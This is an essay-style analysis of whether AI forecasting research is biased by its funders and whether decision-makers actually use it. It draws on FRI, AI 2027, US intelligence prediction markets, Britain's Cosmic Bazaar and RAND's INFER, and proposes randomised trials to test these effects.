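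That extra year could still have another cause. Someone who becomes convinced that AI is close may then look for a job at an AI company, so the surveys from the months before the move matter. If the person's forecast had already changed before they applied, the new salary did not cause the change. If it changed after they arrived, pay, colleagues or what they learned about unreleased models might have influenced them. A cleaner test would be a forecaster who switches from one foundation's grant to another's but keeps the same workplace and colleagues.

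Fifty people would probably be too few to detect whether changing payer affects forecast dates. If the change in a person's date between surveys typically differs from the average change by about five years, a researcher would need roughly 100 people who changed payer and 100 who did not to have a good chance of detecting a two-year effect. Detecting a one-year effect would take about 400 in each group.

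Donors could record when each applicant expects advanced AI to arrive before deciding whom to fund. Comparing the dates given by accepted and rejected applicants would show whether donors favour people who agree with them. To test whether the money itself changes forecasts, donors could then choose by lottery among applicants of nearly equal merit and ask everyone again two years later. Any difference that had developed between winners and losers would be an effect of the grant. Donors would need to pay the losers something to keep answering, or only the most committed would reply.

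An experiment on single commissions would be quicker. If an AI company and a foundation concerned with AI risk both agreed to take part, FRI could ask several hundred forecasters the same questions, telling a random half that the client was the company and the other half that it was the foundation. It could also collect a confidential forecast from each person alongside the one the client would see. Comparing the two would reveal forecasters who tell the client something they do not believe, although a one-off fee puts much less pressure on people than a grant that covers their salary.

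## Do decision-makers use the work, and would they use it more if they paid

An accurate, honest forecast changes nothing if decision-makers never see it or would have made the same choice anyway. Many people read and cite AI forecasts, but public evidence linking a particular forecast to a decision is much rarer. Most of the linked decisions are donors' grants or individuals' career choices. Government funding has not guaranteed use either, since US intelligence agencies paid for forecasts for a decade and their analysts almost never put them in reports.

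Uptake means use in a real decision. Suppose an institute forecasts that a country's data centres will need 10 gigawatts of electricity by 2030. An official in the energy ministry reading the forecast, or citing it in a consultation paper, doesn't count as uptake. If colleagues argue about the figure at a meeting on new power stations, that counts as weak uptake, provided the ministry has a decision to make. But the forecast has clearly changed something only if the ministry approves, say, four power stations because of it instead of the two it had planned.

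Evidence that research influenced a decision is the hardest to collect. Publishers can count website visitors and anyone can search for citations, but only the people at a meeting know what they discussed. To show that a forecast changed a ministry's decision, someone also has to know what the ministry would have done without it.

### Influence that outsiders cannot check

Josh Rosenberg made some of the largest claims of influence in a reply under *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, where Abramovitch had demanded visible results. Rosenberg wrote that FRI had informed decisions about AI companies' scaling policies, which set out the safeguards a company needs as its models become more capable. He said FRI had also advised senior US national security officials and informed research at American and British agencies. He added that senior people in US national security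 were interested in FRI's ForecastBench results, which suggested that AI could catch up with the best human forecasters in about a year.

Rosenberg believes the work on scaling policies affected important decisions, but could not share many of the details. Outsiders don't know which companies were involved, what they had planned or what they changed. The claim is plausible because a company has to decide how much risk justifies a costly safeguard, and FRI forecasts such risks. But the public evidence shows at most that forecasts informed a discussion, and even that relies on FRI's own account.

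A list of successes would also mean little without the number of attempts. Suppose FRI advised 20 organisations, and each had a 10% chance of changing its policy soon afterwards for unrelated reasons. Even if its advice had no effect, FRI would see about two apparent successes, and the chance of at least one would be 88%. FRI could publish how many clients it advised and how many reported a change, without naming them. A company could also confirm that it had moved a safety threshold after reading a forecast, but keep the forecast private.

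The public evidence that FRI's work is used consists mostly of citations. Rosenberg mentions citations in the International AI Safety Report, which is written for policymakers, and in the New York Times, The Economist and Bloomberg. FRI has also presented to or spoken with the Congressional Budget Office, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's science and technology department. Those contacts may have informed discussions, but Rosenberg describes their value as mainly potential.

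The Swift Centre's director also said in the same discussion that the centre had worked with leading AI companies "to inform their decisions" and was advising a British minister's team on a central piece of its policy. The director mentioned an upcoming secondment to an influential decision-making committee, to improve its forecasting and scenario analysis. Advising the minister's team is closer to a decision than a newspaper citation is, since the team had a policy to settle. But the director did not name the minister or the policy, and the work was still in progress, so nobody could yet say whether the advice had changed anything.

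One reader worried that helping AI companies make decisions might do more harm than good. The director could not give specifics, but hinted that the work related to testing models for dangerous behaviour. Proving that forecasts influenced a company would not settle the reader's worry, because a forecast can help a company do something harmful more efficiently.

### Open Philanthropy's request for benchmarks

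The best-documented decision came from a donor, Open Philanthropy, which invited proposals for better AI benchmarks. Rosenberg says FRI's 2022 tournament partly inspired the invitation. The tournament's forecasters expected AI systems to reach the top of most existing benchmarks within a few years. FRI also found that scores on those benchmarks had little bearing on why people disagreed about AI's effects. If people who fear AI and people who don't would keep their opinions whatever a model scored, a donor who wants to settle their disagreement should fund different tests.

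According to Rosenberg, Open Philanthropy's public write-up cites the tournament, and FRI heard that the tournament played a role in the decision. This is better evidence than a citation alone because it includes a reason the forecasts would matter. But the account comes from FRI, and "partially inspired" leaves open whether Open Philanthropy would have made the same request anyway, since anyone watching benchmark scores rise could have reached a similar conclusion.

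The forecasters' mistakes did little harm here, because scores rose faster than they predicted, which made new benchmarks even more urgent than they thought. A forecast can be far off and still support the right choice if the error doesn't change which option is best.

Open Philanthropy was also FRI's largest known donor, so it had more reason than most organisations to read FRI's work. FRI has since completed research that Coefficient Giving commissioned to guide its grants. The case shows that a donor can use the research it pays for, but it is little evidence of whether a ministry would use the same research without paying for it.

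### Readers and players of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* drew about a million visitors to its website, far more people than most forecasts reach. On Manifund, the AI Futures Project lists positive reactions from Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist; Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; and Dean Ball, a policy writer whose views differ from the team's. Evidence about senior officials is weaker. A commenter on Abramovitch's post thought the US vice president had read the scenario but gave no source, and even if he had read it, that would not show that he acted on it.

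The team had also run about 35 of its tabletop exercises in 2025, each with 8 to 14 players, so about 280 to 490 people took part if nobody played twice. Two people told the team that an exercise had led them to change careers. That is less than 1% of the players, though others may have changed direction without saying so. The exercises spread by word of mouth, so many players probably already took the subject seriously.

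The AI Futures Project planned several exercises for senior officials in Washington in May 2025 and hoped to reach hundreds of people there by the end of the year. It also planned a "playbook" for the US government to use once advanced AI exists. The only decisions its fundraising page links to the work are the two career changes, and it mentions no law, regulation or company policy that came from the scenario.

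Even if a scenario influenced a policy decision, the link would be hard to prove. Suppose a legislator reads *AI 2027* in May and votes in September to make AI companies report dangerous abilities in their models. The legislator may have read the scenario because they were already worried, and might have voted the same way without it. A scenario can also influence people gradually by giving them a shared story to argue about, which wouldn't show up in any single vote. Donors can reasonably hope for this kind of influence, but it is very hard to distinguish from no effect.

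### Careers and grants

AI timeline forecasts most clearly influence people who are deciding what work to do. Rosenberg points out that 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, bases some of its advice on these forecasts.

A student can start work on AI safety now, or first take a four-year doctorate that would double how much they achieve in each later year. Suppose the work is useful only until advanced AI arrives, which will be in either three or 13 years. If it arrives in three years, starting now gives the student three useful years and the doctorate gives none. If it arrives in 13, starting now gives 13 useful years, while the doctorate leaves nine years at double the output, equal to 18 useful years without it. The student should start now only if the chance of arrival in three years is above 62.5%.

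A forecast that raises the student's estimate from 55% to 70% should therefore change their choice, but one that raises it from 20% to 40% shouldn't, even though it doubles the estimate. Forecasters seldom know a reader's threshold, so a forecast with a million readers may change the plans of only a few.

Career choices can be hard to attribute to a forecast. Ozzie Gooen had several reasons for leaving QURI, including worry that AI might arrive soon, and he did not credit a particular forecast.

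Grantmakers face the same kind of choice with larger sums. The Future Fund gave its AI estimates enough weight that it offered prizes for changing them. Outside AI, a commenter on Abramovitch's post thought that research into how hard it is to produce cultivated meat had plausibly improved how donors spent millions of dollars, because they could fund cage-free campaigns for hens instead. Another reader doubted that the research had moved donors in the right direction.

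These examples suggest that some people use forecasts they haven't paid for. But many of these users belong to the same small community as the forecasters and their donors. Unlike civil servants, they already think in probabilities and can often change a plan without asking a committee, so they can use forecasts more easily.

### US intelligence agencies paid for forecasts and rarely used them

Governments provide a better test of whether payment leads to use, because they have funded forecasts for their own analysts. Most of these forecasts were about geopolitics, so some of the lessons may not carry over to AI.

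In 2010 the US intelligence agencies opened a prediction market on their classified network. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that about 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts on it. The market's forecasts later proved more accurate than those in traditional intelligence reports. Participants traded points instead of money, to avoid conflicts of interest. An earlier Pentagon plan for a market had collapsed in 2003 after an outcry about people betting on national security.

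IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, ran a forecasting competition from 2010 to 2015, which the Good Judgment Project won. *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) puts the project's advantage over the agencies' classified prediction market at 25% to 30%.

Analysts used very little of this work. One person interviewed by Samotin and colleagues estimated that analysts had cited the market in 10 to 20 finished reports over its whole life. That is at most about two a year, or one for every 9,500 forecasts. None of the interviewees knew of any attempt to include forecasts made with the Good Judgment Project's methods in finished reports, though the agencies did circulate its training material. Funding for the market ran out in 2020.

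No office was willing to make the market's forecasts a regular part of intelligence reports. The National Intelligence Council, which produces assessments for the intelligence agencies as a whole, took charge of the market for a time, then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a finished system was not their job, because their mandate was to research new methods. The government paid for the market, but the analysts who were supposed to use its forecasts did not, so to them the forecasts were free, much like forecasts funded by a donor.

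Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals about what had gone wrong. Fifteen cited bureaucratic politics, 14 cited decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities, and 12 said people didn't know how accurate the forecasts were. Only two mentioned that the platforms were hard to use, and only two mentioned that people distrusted unfamiliar methods.

Analysts had little to gain by citing the prediction market and something to lose. The market gave a junior analyst's opinion as much weight as a senior one's, and scores would leave a record of who had been wrong. One analyst had assumed the market was for "people who were bored". Another interviewee said that most important foreign policy choices don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%.

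The choice of questions made this worse. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* argues that IARPA's tournaments favoured questions that were easy to write and settle over ones relevant to policy. IARPA wanted to measure accuracy, so it needed many clear answers quickly. It got good evidence about who could forecast, but from different questions than a minister or general would have asked.

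The interviews have limits as evidence. Samotin and colleagues found many of the participants through earlier forecasting projects, and they inferred the obstacles from answers to a question about how to make new programmes last. For instance, they counted someone who suggested a mobile phone app as saying that the platforms were hard to use. Ciocca and colleagues also report 25 interviews, but the two papers share an author and some remarks, so they probably draw on the same conversations.

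The two papers' findings on what officials want seem to conflict. Ciocca and colleagues found that most interviewees preferred percentages to words, which are less precise. Under official guidance, an analyst who writes "likely" can mean anything from 55% to 80%. Yet more than half of Samotin and colleagues' interviewees mentioned a lack of interest in numerical probabilities. The interviewees already knew about crowd forecasting, so they may have wanted percentages more than the decision-makers they were describing. People also tend to ask for useful features in products they would seldom use.

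Many interviewees who complained about a lack of interest thought that one senior official could fix it by asking to see the forecasts, because analysts would then have a career reason to supply them. One interviewee suggested putting some in the President's Daily Brief, the intelligence summary for the president. Most of the 25 interviewees also supported making analysts mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them, but a few feared that analysts would treat this as a formality.

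### INFER, Cosmic Bazaar and newer contracts

The next large American effort was INFER, a public forecasting site that opened in 2022 to inform US policy. According to RAND, Open Philanthropy provided seed funding, and the site was meant to expand to classified government networks. RAND took it over in 2024 and renamed it the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

RAND (2024) gives several examples of how researchers were using its forecasts. A team studying China's ability to make advanced chipmaking equipment compared the crowd's forecasts with those of RAND's own analysts, and expected the results to help shape policy proposals on AI. Another project collected forecasts about Russian disinformation before the 2025 German elections. An unnamed part of the US government received forecasts on conflicts, economic crises and China's AI technology. These forecasts fed into research and perhaps into discussions,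 but RAND mostly described how people would use them later, and did not identify a decision they had changed.

The programme has since closed. RAND's archive records 3,433 forecasters and 200,901 forecasts on 409 questions, but gives no reason for the closure. In 2022, people interviewed by Ciocca and colleagues gave an average chance of 74% that the US government would adopt a crowd forecasting platform within five to ten years, or by 2032 at the latest. But in May 2026, RAND was still explaining to intelligence analysts how forecasting could fit their existing methods (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, 2026).

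The British government launched its own forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) describes civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies logging on each morning to forecast events such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan or the retreat of Arctic sea ice. The platform ranked them by accuracy but paid no prizes. By April 2021 it had attracted 1,300 forecasters from 41 departments and several allied countries. It had 2,000 by February 2023, when INFER (2023) announced that INFER and Cosmic Bazaar would compare forecasts on the same science and technology questions.

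Ciocca and colleagues suggest Cosmic Bazaar as a possible model for the United States, largely because many people took part. But the American market had more than twice as many participants and still hardly affected intelligence reports. Britain has not published a comparable count of reports that used Cosmic Bazaar's forecasts, and its intelligence services have good reasons for secrecy. The Swift Centre's director, a former Treasury adviser, has written that Britain closed its internal forecasting market, which was probably Cosmic Bazaar.

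Cosmic Bazaar may still have done some good that wouldn't show up in citations. Its forecasters worked in the departments that might use the results, so a diplomat who learned to say "30%" instead of "possible" could take the habit into meetings. The government could have benefited from this even if nobody read the combined forecasts.

More recent contracts for AI research are more promising than IARPA's because the clients can act on the answers themselves. The EU's AI Office, a client of both Epoch AI and METR, enforces rules on AI companies. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, another of Epoch's clients, decides which research to fund. But a contract shows only that somebody wanted advice, and neither agency has publicly linked a decision to the work.

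Decision-makers can use forecasts they didn't pay for. GovAI relies mainly on donors, for example, but a regulator could use GovAI's forecast to avoid choosing a computing threshold that covers too many models to supervise.

### What clients change

Clients' most useful contribution is probably choosing the question. A public platform might ask when AI will reach human level, but a health ministry might need to know whether a particular check on DNA orders would halve the risk of an AI-assisted epidemic. The Swift Centre's director has found that senior officials often don't know which risks to look at, and want help with that before they want a probability. Forecasters who work with a client can help find the question, which they would have to guess if they were writing for the public.

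Decision-makers who pay for the work also set the deadline. If a minister has to decide by 1 March, a rough forecast in February is more useful than an excellent one in April. Academic researchers and donor-funded institutes can usually wait for better data. Their work may be more accurate as a result, but it will arrive after the minister has decided.

The right format depends on who will read the forecast. One policymaker told Ciocca and colleagues that forecasts should round probabilities to the nearest 5%, so as not to exaggerate their precision. Others wanted to know who the forecasters were, why they had been chosen and what evidence they had used. The Swift Centre's director warns that officials may remove a bare percentage from a minister's briefing because it looks too technical. The centre has launched a competition to turn its AI forecasts into policy advice, with options and recommendations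 for specific decision-makers.

Like investors, other clients often keep the answer private. If an AI company learns that one of its safeguards is likely to fail, its competitors may need the same information. A client can also commission a forecast to support a choice it has already made.

Even accurate forecasts that an organisation wants can go unused. One commenter on the EA Forum had watched organisations ignore good forecasts of product demand, delays and overspending, because acting on them would have forced a manager to admit a mistake or give up some control. Paying for forecasts does not remove that problem, but it may help a little if the person who pays also has the authority to act on them and would be embarrassed to have wasted the money.

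Fees can also exclude willing users. Before the Swift Centre's director joined it, the Bank of England and a training team that serves 50,000 British officials had shown interest in forecasting workshops. The director could not find funding for the workshops, or for the six months needed to get through the government's purchasing process. A donor could have paid for those six months and let the officials choose the questions.

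Paying clients would use forecasts more often than other readers even if payment had no effect. An organisation that buys a forecast usually has a decision in mind, while someone who reads a free one may only be curious. This difference in interest could fully explain any higher use among paying clients.

### A trial of forecasts in real decisions

An experiment could separate these explanations. It should start with decisions that people make often and can record without revealing secrets, such as grants, software purchases or small policy pilots. Governments are unlikely to let researchers withhold forecasts at random from leaders deciding whether to go to war.

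Each participant would register an upcoming decision, the options, the one they currently preferred and any probability that might change their mind. Forecasters would then prepare a forecast for every decision. A random half of the participants would receive their forecast before deciding, and the other half would receive it afterwards. To make sure any effect came from the forecast and not from the extra attention, the second group would receive a background briefing of the same length, without probabilities, before deciding.

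The researchers would count how many people in each group chose something other than their first preference. Some people would change their minds even without a forecast, so the trial needs a group that doesn't get one. If 20% of people changed without a forecast and 35% changed with one, the trial would need about 140 decisions in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If forecasts raised the share only from 20% to 25%, it would need about 1,100 decisions in each group.

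A large foundation could supply a few hundred grant decisions, but few ministries could supply that many. The organisers could pool decisions from several foundations, charities and city governments, and use AI to produce cheap forecasts. They should assign whole teams to one group or the other, because colleagues will talk to each other. This would require more decisions, since members of a team tend to decide alike.

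A forecast can change a decision without improving it. For questions that settle within a year, the researchers could check which choices turned out well. For the rest, they could ask independent reviewers to judge the decisions without knowing who had received a forecast. A trial on grant decisions would also be weak evidence of how a government would use a forecast of advanced AI in the 2030s, though it would be a bad sign for the field if forecasts didn't change even routine grant decisions.

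The same experiment could test whether paying for a forecast makes organisations more likely to use it. Suppose 200 organisations agree to buy a forecast for $5,000, and the researchers refund a random 100 of them before delivering it. All 200 were willing to pay, so the two groups should be equally interested on average. If 50 of those that paid used the forecast in a decision, compared with 30 of those refunded, the fee probably made organisations take the forecast more seriously. If about 50 in each group used it, the fee only identified organisations that already cared, and a donor could find those by asking organisations to commit staff time instead.
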